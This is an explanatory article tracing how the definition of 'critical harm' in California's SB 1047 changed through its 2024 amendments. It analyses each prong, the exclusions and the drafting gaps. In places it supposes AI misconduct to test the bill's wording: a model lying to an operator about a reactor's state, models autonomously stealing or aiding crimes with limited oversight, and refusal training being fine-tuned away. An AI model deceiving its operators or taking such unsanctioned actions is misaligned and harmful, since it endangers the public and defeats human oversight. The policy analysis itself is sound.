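# How the definition of "critical harm" changed in California's SB 1047 during 2024

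## The definition as introduced, February to May 2024

Senate Bill 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and guard against those dangers. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill used the term "critical harm" for the outcomes developers would have had to prevent, and most of its duties depended directly or indirectly on what that term covered.

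The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill, which in California means that they promoted it from outside the legislature. Wiener had already published an outline, SB 294, in September 2023. His office described it in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* as a framework under which AI labs would test their most advanced models and tell the state how they planned to respond to any risks they found. SB 1047 put that idea into full statutory language.

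The bill at first applied to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in 2024, and those that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on standard benchmarks. Senator Scott Wiener estimated that the largest models of the time used about 10^25 operations. Encode Justice estimated that a model above the threshold would cost at least $100 million to develop, and noted that none yet existed publicly. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Wiener's office stressed that the duties would not apply to startups building less powerful models.

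A California bill goes through committees and a floor vote in one house, then in the other. Whenever its author or a committee changes it, the Legislature reprints the whole text under a new date, with deletions struck through and additions in italics, and the new version replaces the old one. An objection to SB 1047 made in April may therefore concern wording that was removed by July. *Bill Texts* (2024), from the legislative tracking service LegiScan, lists ten amended versions between the introduced text and the enrolled text of 3 September, the final wording sent to the governor. The dated history in LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) gives the legislative action behind each version up to July.

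| Amended version (2024) | House | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Senate | Author's amendments before the Judiciary Committee hearing |
| 8 April | Senate | Amendments from the Judiciary Committee |
| 16 April | Senate | Author's amendments before the Governmental Organization Committee hearing |
| 30 April | Senate | Author's amendments before the Appropriations Committee hearing |
| 16 May | Senate | Amendments from the Appropriations Committee |
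| 5 June | Assembly | Author's amendments before the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee hearing |
| 20 June | Assembly | Amendments from the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee |
| 3 July | Assembly | Amendments from the Judiciary Committee |
| 19 August | Assembly | Amendments from the Appropriations Committee |
| 22 August | Assembly | Floor amendments |

### The February list

In the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the bill as Wiener introduced it, the definition of critical harm was one line long. It meant "a harm listed in paragraph (1) of subdivision (n)". Subdivision (n) defined a different term, "hazardous capability", and the list of harms sat inside that definition. It had four items:

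- **Weapons prong:** someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and "mass casualties" result.
- **Cyberattack prong:** cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause at least $500 million of damage, in one incident or in several related ones.
- **Autonomous-conduct prong:** an AI model causes at least $500 million of damage by acting autonomously in a way that would violate the Penal Code, the state's main criminal statute, if a human did it.
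- **Catch-all prong:** other threats to public safety and security of "comparable severity".

A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to enable one of these harms and the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". This counterfactual test compares what a person could do with the model to what they could do without any covered model. Suppose a would-be poisoner asks a model for a nerve agent recipe. If they could follow the recipe almost as easily from a book in any university library, the model's answer does not amount to a hazardous capability. If the model can also diagnose the failed steps that defeat most amateurs, it probably does. The bill had no measure of "significantly", so the cases in between were a matter of judgment.

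Because the definition referred to "a covered model" rather than "the covered model", its counterfactual test compared access to a covered model with access to none. A developer therefore could not escape the definition by showing that a rival's covered model already gave the same help. The baseline did include smaller models, search engines and textbooks. The Assembly removed the test in June.

The counterfactual test was part of the definition of hazardous capability, not of the harms themselves, so on a literal reading it applied only to duties that mentioned hazardous capabilities. Most of the developer's duties did, but two did not. Before releasing a model that had not qualified for relief from the main duties, a developer had to prevent people from using it to create a derivative model (a copy, a modified version or a combination with other software) that was then used to cause a critical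 harm. The developer also had to set reasonable requirements for the makers of derivative models, with the same aim. The omission of the test from these two duties looks more like a drafting error than a choice, but it would have made them harder for a court to interpret.

A further clause widened the definition to include capabilities that would appear only after fine-tuning (further training on new data) and other modifications by "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities". Developers commonly train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but skilled outsiders can often undo that training. Under this clause, a capability counted if experts could bring it out by modifying the model, even if the original model refused to use it. The February text did not limit how much work the experts could do. With extensive retraining, an expert might give a model a capability it had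 barely a trace of before, and the clause did not distinguish between bringing out an existing ability and adding a new one.

### What the wording left open

The bill did not define "mass casualties," a phrase that appeared only in the weapons prong. The cyberattack and autonomous-conduct prongs measured harm only in dollars, so an incident that caused many deaths but moderate damage could fall outside both.

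Suppose a hacker uses a covered model to break into the control systems of a regional power grid during a heat wave, killing two hundred people and causing $300 million in equipment damage and lost business. The weapons prong does not apply, since malicious code is not a CBRN weapon. The cyberattack prong requires $500 million in damage, but the bill did not define "damage." The attack would meet that threshold only if a court also counted the deaths, for example by valuing each life at $2 million, which would add $400 million. The autonomous-conduct prong has the same $500 million threshold, and it would not apply in any case because a human directed the attack.

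The state would then have to rely on the catch-all prong. Its lawyer would argue that two hundred deaths are comparable in severity to the mass casualties in the weapons prong. The developer's lawyer would answer that the legislature had set a specific damage threshold for cyberattacks, that this attack fell below it, and that a general clause should not cover what a specific clause excludes. Both arguments are reasonable, and the text did not settle the dispute. If a nerve agent had killed the same two hundred people, the property damage would have been irrelevant and the only question would have been whether two hundred deaths counted as "mass" casualties.

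The weapons prong required casualties, so it would not have covered a radiological device that killed nobody but made a port unusable, at a cost of several billion dollars. Such a case could also count only through the catch-all.

The autonomous-conduct prong also had problems. Many offences in the Penal Code require intent or knowledge, and the bill did not explain how to apply that requirement to a model. The cyberattack prong included the phrase "multiple related incidents" but this one did not, so it was unclear whether many small, unconnected thefts could add up to $500 million. The words introducing the list described a hazardous capability as one "to be used to enable" a harm, which suggests a user, but this prong was meant to cover a model acting without one. Wiener's text addressed that conflict in the rule for training, which barred a developer from proceeding if "an individual,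 or the covered model itself" might use the capabilities to cause a critical harm. The matching rule for release mentioned only an individual.

### How the definition fed the developer's duties

Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a reasonable safety margin and later modifications. A developer could also make the determination if the model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a smaller model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or lower than a model that already had a determination. The developer then certified the basis for its determination, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office.

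A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model under certain conditions. It had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that set out its tests and safeguards. It could not train the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, the developer had to test the model's capabilities and could try again to make the determination. If it still could not, it had to put reasonable safeguards against critical harm in place before releasing the model, and it could not release the model while the risk remained unreasonable.

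The list of harms determined both which developers could avoid the heavier duties and what the rest had to prevent. The catch-all prong mattered most for the first of these. To make a positive safety determination, a developer had to rule out, with a margin, the three named harms and any unnamed threat of comparable severity, for a model that did not yet exist. It is hard to see how anyone could do this for a truly new model except through the shortcut.

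*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the 2 April hearing, similarly says that most developers would probably be unable to make the determination before training. The staff did not consider this a defect, because the safeguards were meant for exactly that case.

Two weeks later, Wiener renamed the positive safety determination the "limited duty exemption" in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as reprinted on 16 April. The new text also replaced "shall" with "may", making it optional for a developer to determine whether its model qualified. The new name was more accurate because a developer gained relief only from certain duties and could choose to follow the rules instead. To qualify, a developer still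 had to meet the same standard of reasonably excluding the possibility of a hazardous capability.

### Where the categories and the $500 million came from

The legislative findings at the start of the bill explain part of the list. They included a warning that AI without proper human control might help to create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, as well as "weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities". These are the subjects of the weapons and cyberattack prongs. The findings referred to human control only in general terms and did not mention criminal conduct by a model.

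President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is a likelier model for the whole list. The Judiciary Committee's staff noted that SB 1047 used the same 10^26 threshold as the order's reporting rules. According to Wikipedia's article on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, Wiener said the bill drew heavily on the order. The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" gave three examples of serious risk: making CBRN weapons much easier for non-experts to obtain, enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, and evading human control through deception. The first three prongs of SB 1047 cover roughly the same subjects in the same order. The committee's staff did not draw this parallel, but it is fairly safe to infer that the list was modeled on the order.

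The order does not explain the $500 million figure, because its definition had no dollar amounts. Wiener gave no reason for the figure in the findings, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis gives none either, though it runs to 38 pages and quotes him at length on the computing threshold. The staff came closest to a justification when they remarked that the "level of potential carnage" needed for a hazardous capability was substantial. They meant the size of the threshold to reassure readers that the bill dealt only with extreme cases. That explains why the number should be large, but not why it should be $500 million rather than $100 million or $1 billion.

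### Objections in the Senate

The most direct criticism of the $500 million figure came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and supported the bill. It told the Judiciary Committee that the figure was "remarkably high" and would be very hard to assess in early testing. It asked Wiener to remove the threshold from the cyberattack and autonomous-conduct prongs, and to count property damage in the weapons prong.

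The point about testing is good, because an evaluator can find out whether a model writes working attack code against a water utility's control software, but the cost of the damage depends on the target, the defenders and luck. However, without the damage figure, the definition would have covered every cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model made significantly easier, including one that shut a single pumping station for an afternoon. The bill needed some measure of severity to keep its focus on catastrophes. The analysis includes no reply from Wiener on the figure, and he did not change it.

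Industry groups mostly objected to what the definition required of developers. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, the state's largest business lobby, argued that developers could not rule out hazardous capabilities without training and testing a model, and could not train it under the bill without first ruling them out. The committee's staff correctly replied that, under the bill's text, a developer only had to determine *whether* it could rule them out, and could go ahead with safeguards if it could not. The Chamber made a better point in an article published the day after the hearing, which called the certainty needed for the determination "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". Those who certified the determination also risked a perjury charge. By 20 March, however, the bill protected a developer that made a good-faith error, provided it reported the error within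 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

CalChamber also argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm, not with a developer who could not foresee every misuse. This objection concerns the core of the definition, since "to be used to enable" made developers answerable for what other people might do with their models. Wiener generally answered critics that the duties fell on very few companies and followed practices that the leading ones had already adopted.

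Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the harms "speculative fiction" and complained that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm". The staff answered the first charge by citing public warnings from the industry's own leaders. These included a 2023 statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed. Three of the definition's four prongs were narrow enough to refute the second charge. The charge had some merit against the fourth, a catch-all, because a developer could not know in advance everything it covered.

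The committee's staff also objected that "reasonable" and similar terms appeared in so many of the bill's definitions and standards that it was hard to tell what the bill required. Wiener promised to keep working on the balance. One result was probably the new definition of a reportable safety incident in the 16 April text. CalChamber had complained that developers would have to report a model's "unsafe behavior" without knowing what "unsafe" meant. The amended wording covered autonomous behavior that "materially increases the risk of a hazardous capability being used". This was more precise, but it made another duty depend on the list of harms and its unresolved questions.

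Nobody quoted in the analysis asked for a definition of mass casualties or proposed changing the counterfactual test. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as printed on 8 April, contains the four prongs and the counterfactual test exactly as Wiener introduced them, and so does the text of 16 April. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as reprinted on 5 June, shows the words deleted from the 16 May version beside their replacements, and confirms that the February language lasted until the Assembly received the bill.

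Opposition from business groups had little effect on the Senate's votes. According to LegiScan, the Judiciary Committee passed the bill 9–0, the Governmental Organization Committee 11–0 and the Appropriations Committee 5–0. The full Senate approved it 32–1 on 21 May, with seven senators not voting. The version sent to the Assembly still did not define "mass casualties" or explain the $500 million threshold.

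## The Assembly rewrite of June 2024

Scott Wiener amended the list of harms on 5 June, before any Assembly committee heard the bill. *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a summary by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes his amendments as a response to industry concerns. The best-known amendment required covered models to cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, as well as exceed 10^26 operations. The changes to the harms were smaller and lasted fifteen days, until the Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee rewrote the whole definition.

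### Wiener's amendments of 5 June

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), as amended on 5 June, applied the autonomous-conduct prong to conduct that would violate the Penal Code if a human "with the necessary mental state" did it. The quoted words addressed a gap in the February text, under which a developer could have argued that a model has no intent and therefore cannot commit a crime. Under the new wording, a court would assume the mental state and ask only whether the act would then be a crime. This made the prong somewhat wider, or at least removed a defense.

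The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called the change a technical fix. One reader replied that it might greatly widen the bill, because almost any act is a crime if you assume a bad enough motive. Explaining how a crime works is usually legal, for example, but doing so to help a criminal may not be. The word "autonomously" could exclude such cases, but the reader argued that if it excluded everything that passes through a human, it would also exclude a model that got an operator to flip a switch by lying about the state of a reactor. The reactor example is a good one, and the text did not settle it. Ordinary question-answering is less of a worry, since few people would call it autonomous and the damage still had to reach $500 million.

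Wiener also narrowed the prong by requiring that the conduct cause bodily harm to another person, or theft of or harm to property. A model that illegally recorded millions of private conversations would probably have fallen outside it, even if the recordings caused $500 million in damage. Mowshowitz doubted that this requirement would matter much in practice, and he was probably right, because most crimes that do that much damage involve somebody's property. The dollar threshold still applied to bodily harm, so the prong did not cover a model that killed people but caused less than $500 million in damage.

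The catch-all prong changed from "other threats" to "other grave threats". This added little, because the threats already had to be of comparable severity to the named harms. Wiener also tied the dollar amounts to California's consumer price index from 2026, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. At 3% inflation, the $500 million threshold would have reached about $580 million after five years. Without indexing, rising prices would have slowly widened the definition.

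The counterfactual test changed more. Previously, a harm had to be significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model. Wiener added the words "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption", so the baseline now included exempt covered models as well as search engines and textbooks. MultiState took the new words to mean that the definition did not apply to exempt models, but the phrase specifies which models are excluded from the baseline. Mowshowitz credited Charles Foster with pointing out that the change raised the baseline. Mowshowitz welcomed it because a comparison with a world without any covered models could have become absurd.

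The new baseline was circular, however, because a model qualified for the exemption if it had no hazardous capability, and whether it had one depended on which other models qualified. Regulators could have worked around this by assessing models in order of release, but dangerous models might then have become exempt through a series of small increases in capability. If each new model gave slightly more help with a weapon than the last exempt one, no single model would make the harm "significantly" easier, but the tenth might be far more dangerous than the first.

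The rewrite also lowered the standard of proof for developers. Instead of having to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability, they had to provide "reasonable assurance" that it did not have one and would not come close to having one. Under the new text, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. This addressed the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint in April that the required certainty was almost impossible to obtain.

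### The committee's new definition

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) published its analysis for a hearing on 18 June and included the full text of the bill with the committee's proposed amendments. The table shows the proposed wording beside the two earlier versions.

| Part of the definition | February to May | 5 June | Committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the model | Capability "to be used to enable" a harm | Unchanged | Harm "caused or enabled" by a covered model or derivative |
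| Comparison | Significantly more difficult without a covered model | Significantly more difficult without a non-exempt covered model | None, but harm from public information does not count |
| Weapons prong | Mass casualties | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Cyberattack prong | $500 million | Unchanged | Mass casualties or $500 million |
| Autonomous-conduct prong | $500 million, from a Penal Code violation | $500 million, from a violation that harms a person or property | Mass casualties or $500 million, from a serious or violent felony |
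| Catch-all prong | Other threats | Other grave threats | Other grave harms |

The committee's staff objected that the bill switched between two terms, "hazardous capability" and "critical harm", for the same dangers. Their version dropped "hazardous capability", listed the harms directly under "critical harm", and based the developer's duties on the risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. This also removed an inconsistency in the February text, where two of the duties mentioned critical harms without the counterfactual test.

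The Assembly rewrite also removed the limited duty exemption. Assembly staff quoted and agreed with CalChamber's argument that developers had to claim the exemption before training a model but couldn't test the model until it was trained. Senate staff had rejected that argument in April. Assembly staff added that the bill was based on the assumption that very large models were risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them.

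Every developer of a covered model now had the full set of duties, a result CalChamber is very unlikely to have wanted. *thoughts on sb 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that losing the exemption made the bill more costly without improving safety. That seems right for a model that is plainly weaker than others already known to be harmless. The definition of critical harm no longer helped determine which developers could avoid the heavier duties, only what they all had to prevent.

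The phrase "caused or enabled" covered more ways a model could contribute to harm. "Caused" included a model acting without a user, which the old words "to be used to enable" did not describe well. "Enabled" had been in the bill from the start, but the counterfactual test had limited it to help that made a significant difference. Without that test, a small contribution might be enough. Wiener added a qualifier to "enabled" later in the summer.

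The harm could also come from a covered model derivative. This included an unmodified copy, a copy combined with other software, and a copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computing power needed for a covered model. The staff doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of copies that other people had changed so much. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4's training had used 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). OpenAI had said that fine-tuning began to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. On those numbers, the original training used about 65 million times as much text as fine-tuning might need to change the model's behavior. The committee responded by letting the Frontier Model Division adjust the fine-tuning threshold from 2027.

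Including derivatives partly replaced an older clause, which had counted capabilities that appeared only after outside experts modified a model. The committee removed that clause from the definition and instead required developers to describe how their tests dealt with later modifications.

The new duties did not fully match the new definition. Before release, a developer had to assess whether its model was "reasonably capable of causing a critical harm" and put safeguards in place against its "causing" one, but the ban on release applied if the model could "cause or enable" a critical harm. If a terrorist killed people with a weapon built on a model's advice, most people would say that the terrorist caused the deaths and the model enabled them. Read literally, the duty to assess did not cover this case, which was the main concern of the weapons prong. The drafting was careless, though a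 court would probably have read "enabling" into the duty, since the definition itself covered enabled harms.

### Deaths and felonies

The rewrite widened the list most clearly by counting mass casualties as an alternative to $500 million of damage in the cyberattack and autonomous-conduct prongs. Previously, an attack on a power grid that killed two hundred people and did $300 million of damage could qualify only under the catch-all prong. It could now qualify as a cyberattack if two hundred deaths were "mass casualties", a term the bill still did not define. The committee did not add damage as an alternative to mass casualties in the weapons prong, so a radiological device that closed a port without killing anyone could still qualify only under the catch-all.

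The rewrite also narrowed the autonomous-conduct prong in one respect, by requiring the conduct to amount to "a serious or violent felony". Earlier versions had accepted any violation of the Penal Code. The code already lists which felonies count as serious and which as violent. The lists include murder, kidnapping, robbery and arson, but leave out most fraud and computer crime. If a model acting by itself had stolen $500 million from bank accounts, the 5 June text would have covered it, because that text named theft. Under the committee's version, the state would probably have had to argue that the theft was also a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or that it was grave enough for the catch-all.

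The staff did not explain either change. The damage threshold already excluded petty crimes, so limiting the prong to grave crimes mainly removed large financial crimes.

The rewrite changed "threats" to "harms" in the catch-all. This narrowed it slightly, because a threat can exist before any harm occurs. The change made little difference to the developer's duties, which were already about the risk of harm.

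### Public information in place of the counterfactual test

The committee's staff thought the counterfactual test was too broad. They wrote that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot on a stabbing spree, because "the creator of the model could just as easily have picked up a knife". The example is a little strained, since under the 5 June text the spree would also have had to cause $500 million of damage, but the principle is sound. Asking what a person could have done without the model makes sense when that person wants to do harm and uses the model to help. If the model acts by itself, perhaps nobody wanted the harm, and it hardly matters that someone could have caused it in another way.

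That is a stronger reason to drop the test for autonomous conduct than for everything else. Wiener and the sponsors had told the staff that the test was meant for information that a model might provide but that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore removed the test from every prong and excluded only harms that came from information in a covered model's output that was "otherwise publicly accessible".

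A developer would be in the same position under the February and June texts if a covered model repeated information about a weapon from a well-known public website and a user went on to cause mass casualties. Under the February text, the harm would not have been significantly more difficult to cause without the model, because the user could have found the same page with a search engine. Under the June text, the exclusion for public information would apply.

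The results differ if the information is public but hard to find. For example, a model might collect facts scattered across dozens of obscure papers in several languages and put them in order. That could save an amateur years, so the model probably had a hazardous capability under the February test. The June exclusion did not depend on how hard the information was to find, and its wording allowed two readings. If "information" meant the separate facts, all of them were public and the harm did not count. If it meant the finished compilation, which existed nowhere else, the harm did count. The first reading would have left out one of the more worrying things a capable model can do.

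The committee narrowed the definition for public knowledge but widened it for nearly everything else. For example, an attacker might use a covered model to scan thousands of computers for a known flaw, which ordinary software does just as well. The counterfactual test would have excluded that help, but the new exclusion did not, because the model was performing a task rather than providing information. Private information that made only a small difference could now count as well.

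The staff called their solution imperfect and named two flaws. One was that advanced AI would in effect inherit protections that online services have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from most liability for what their users post. A website is generally not liable for hosting a stranger's dangerous instructions, and a developer would similarly not be held responsible under SB 1047 for a model that repeated them. The exclusion was narrower than Section 230, which blocks many kinds of lawsuit. It only removed a harm from this one bill and left developers' duties under other laws in place.

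The other flaw was that information online might itself have come from an advanced AI, since the wording did not require the public source to be independent of covered models. If one model produced a new method and a user posted it, any other model could then repeat the method without the resulting harm counting as critical harm. The same might have applied to later harm from the first model.

The exclusion had a smaller gap that the staff did not mention. It covered information from "a covered model", while the definition also counted harms from derivatives. On a literal reading, a developer could rely on the exclusion when its original model repeated a public fact, but not when a fine-tuned copy did.

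Wiener promised to keep working with the committee on a narrow exemption for information that models produce, and revised the exclusion before the final vote. He also agreed to restructure enforcement with the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

### The hearing on 18 June

Wiener accepted the amendments at the start of the hearing. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), he mentioned the removal of the limited duty exemption and referred members to the analysis for the other changes. He described catastrophic harm as a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or harm above $500 million, but did not mention that deaths from a cyberattack or from a model's own conduct would now count separately.

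The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that the definition of critical harm had not been at issue and that nobody had raised objections to it with her directly. None of the opponents who testified that day objected to the list of harms in the definition. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber said her organization was still reviewing the amendments, which she called the most substantial so far. She acknowledged that the bill was now more straightforward, but objected to the thresholds for covered models, the shutdown requirement, the duties after training and developers' liability for what others did with their models.

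That last objection did concern the definition, because the word "enabled" made developers answerable for other people's acts. Another opponent, who ran a weather-forecasting company in San Diego, feared being liable if an arsonist used his forecasts, which help land managers prevent forest fires, to pick the driest day. He admitted that the bill did not cover his model, but thought he might one day spend $100 million on training. Even then, a fire would have had to qualify under the catch-all, and the exclusion would have covered a forecast that anyone could look up. It would not have covered a private forecast for a single valley, and without the counterfactual test there was no clear rule about how much such a forecast had to help the arsonist.

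The consensus Bauer-Kahan described was mostly about which events were terrible, and there was less agreement about the threshold. The Future of Life Institute had called $500 million remarkably high, while *thoughts on sb 1047* called the bar for massive harm somewhat too low, though not a terrible choice.

The committee's vice chair, the Republican Joe Patterson, complained that he had not had time to hear from everyone the rewrite would affect. The day before, he had seen people outside his office trying to make sense of the amendments. Bauer-Kahan apologized for the short notice. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) records eight votes in favor and none against, with Patterson and the other two Republicans not voting. The Legislature printed the amended bill on 20 June and sent it to the Judiciary Committee, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

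## Causation, cyberattacks and exclusions in the July and August 2024 texts

After the June rewrite, the Legislature printed three more amended versions of SB 1047. The first followed the Assembly Judiciary Committee's vote on 2 July, the second followed the Appropriations Committee's vote on 15 August, and the third contained the floor amendments of 22 August. In the final version, only the weapons and catch-all parts of the definition still had their June wording. The table compares the June text with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled text that went to the governor.

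| Part of the definition | June text | Enrolled text | Version that made the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal link | "Caused or enabled" | "Caused or materially enabled" | 19 August |
| Weapons prong | Mass casualties | Unchanged | None |
| Cyberattack prong | Any cyberattack on critical infrastructure | A model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it | Between 20 June and 19 August |
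| Autonomous-conduct prong | Autonomous conduct amounting to a serious or violent felony | Conduct with limited human oversight amounting to a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Between 20 June and 19 August |
| Catch-all prong | Other grave harms | Unchanged | None |
| Public-information exclusion | "Otherwise publicly accessible" | Reasonably accessible to an ordinary person | 19 August |
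| Combined-software exclusion | None | Added | Between 20 June and 19 August |
| Developer exclusion | None | Added | 19 August |

The word "materially" seems to have been added to the definition by the Appropriations amendments in August. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), describing the 3 July text, wrote that developers could not release a model that might "cause or enable" a critical harm, and another firm, Orrick (2024), still referred to "enabling" one on 19 July. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the whole definition from a marked-up copy made after those amendments, apparently the 19 August text, and noted that "materially" was new. The definition he quoted matches the enrolled one. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows the same definition in the 22 August text, so the floor amendments probably didn't change it.

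Some of the other changes are harder to date. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Nathan Calvin wrote on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the developer exclusion and the phrase "ordinary person" among the August changes. It does not list the combined-software exclusion or the new wording of the cyberattack and autonomous-conduct prongs. Those three changes may therefore date from 3 July, although they could also be August changes that Calvin left out.

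Calvin said the August amendments came from conversations with industry, academic and open-source groups, while Mowshowitz traced many of them to the AI company Anthropic. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argued that misreadings of the text had also influenced the final amendment. It is unclear who asked for the "precise instructions" requirement or the new test for a model's own conduct.

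### "Materially enabled"

Under the June text, a model could "enable" a harm by making a very small contribution to it. Adding "materially" ruled out trivial help, but the bill did not define the term. Mowshowitz took it to mean a significant contribution that was "counterfactually important to the outcome". He thought courts would probably have read "enabled" that way anyway.

A court could also have chosen a weaker meaning. In negligence cases, California courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial one. Suppose a model saves an attacker two months on a project that would otherwise take a year. The model's help might well be a substantial factor, but it would be hard to call that help counterfactually important if the attacker would have succeeded without it.

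Mowshowitz's reading would have restored something like the counterfactual test that the Assembly removed in June, but possibly with a different baseline. Under the February test, a developer could not excuse its model by pointing to a rival's. If "materially enabled" meant only that the attacker would have failed without this particular model, two developers with equally dangerous models could each escape responsibility by pointing to the other's. A court would probably have resisted that result, because what other covered models provide expressly does not count under the public-information exclusion.

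The drafters also fixed the June mismatch in the developer's duties by requiring a developer to assess before release whether its model could materially enable a critical harm as well as cause one. The rules on testing procedures kept the older phrase "causing or enabling". This probably made no difference, since a harm counted as critical only if a model had caused or materially enabled it.

### Cyberattacks and weapons

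The final definition counted casualties or damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure only if they resulted from a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting," the attack. A developer could now argue that its model's help was not material, or that it was material but took neither form.

The new wording clearly covers a model that breaks into a water utility by itself, and one that guides an amateur through the break-in step by step. It less clearly covers other kinds of help, such as finding an unknown flaw in the utility's control software or writing an email that tricks an engineer into revealing a password. Either could determine whether the attack succeeds, but neither is obviously a precise instruction for conducting it.

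Computer code is a difficult case because a program is a set of precise instructions for a machine rather than a person. If a model writes an attack program and a person runs it, the person conducts the attack and the model has supplied a tool. A court would probably have counted a finished program, because it would be absurd to cover a written explanation of an attack but not a program that carries it out. It is much less clear whether a court would have counted a fragment of code, or a general tool that the attacker later adapted.

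The bill defined critical infrastructure as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy, public health or safety "in the state". Mowshowitz read this as covering basically anything important to the economy or very important to health and safety. But the words "in the state" set a geographic limit, so an attack on a Texas refinery would have counted only if losing the refinery did serious damage in California.

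The wording of the weapons prong stayed the same from February through the final text and never required precise instructions. If a model helped an amateur past one difficult step in making a nerve agent, and mass casualties followed, the harm could count even if the advice was incomplete. The harm might not count if the model gave the same amount of help with a cyberattack on a power grid. There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently, since programming help is one of the main legitimate uses of AI models and very few people have a legitimate need for help with nerve agents.

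### Conduct with limited oversight

The June text limited the autonomous-conduct prong to serious and violent felonies. The final text instead covered conduct that resulted in death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss, if the model acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The conduct also had to be something that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

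This change brought large financial crimes back into the definition, most of which the June text had probably left out. If a model acting on its own stole $500 million from bank accounts, the theft could meet the final test, because theft requires intent and causes property loss. The definition still excluded offenses based on ordinary carelessness, such as vehicular manslaughter without gross negligence.

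The drafters also removed the instruction to imagine a human "with the requisite mental state", which had kept developers from arguing that a model has no intent. Without it, the outcome of some cases would have depended on what the imagined human was thinking. Suppose a model managing a company's payments sends $600 million to the wrong accounts and the money is never recovered. If a person did this, it would be theft only if it was deliberate. A court would have had to infer or assume intent in at least some cases, because otherwise the prong would have covered very little. The change still weakened the state's position, but it partly met the complaint that almost any act is a crime if you assume a bad enough motive.

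"Limited" oversight was a looser requirement than autonomy. It would have covered a model that a user gave a goal and left running overnight, even though a developer might say the model was following instructions. The new wording also included soliciting or aiding and abetting a crime, so a model that recruited human accomplices could qualify.

That addition may have reached further than the drafters intended. Chatbots answer most questions without any employee watching, so the state could argue that a chatbot that knowingly helped a criminal was aiding a crime while acting with limited oversight. The prong would then cover some of the help with cyberattacks that the "precise instructions" requirement excluded. A developer would reply that the user was supervising the chatbot. That is probably the better reading, but the bill did not specify whose supervision mattered.

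### The three exclusions

Wiener had promised in June to revise the public-information exclusion, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called imperfect. In the final text, the exclusion applied only to information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than covered models and their derivatives.

To illustrate the phrase "ordinary person", Calvin gave the example of expert synthesis of obscure virology papers to make and release a bioweapon. He said this would be a critical harm because most people could not do it from the papers, even though a specialist could. His explanation answers the June question of whether a compilation of scattered public facts is itself public. A developer could still argue that the information is "accessible" because anyone can download the papers, whether or not they understand them. Calvin's reading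 fits the amendment better, but his overview would not have bound a court.

Requiring another source addressed the committee's concern that online information might itself have come from advanced AI. If a covered model invented a dangerous method and a user posted it on a website, the next developer could no longer safely treat the method as public. Counting the website as a separate source would defeat the purpose of the change, though a developer might argue for it. The revised exclusion also applied to information from derivatives, which the June wording had omitted.

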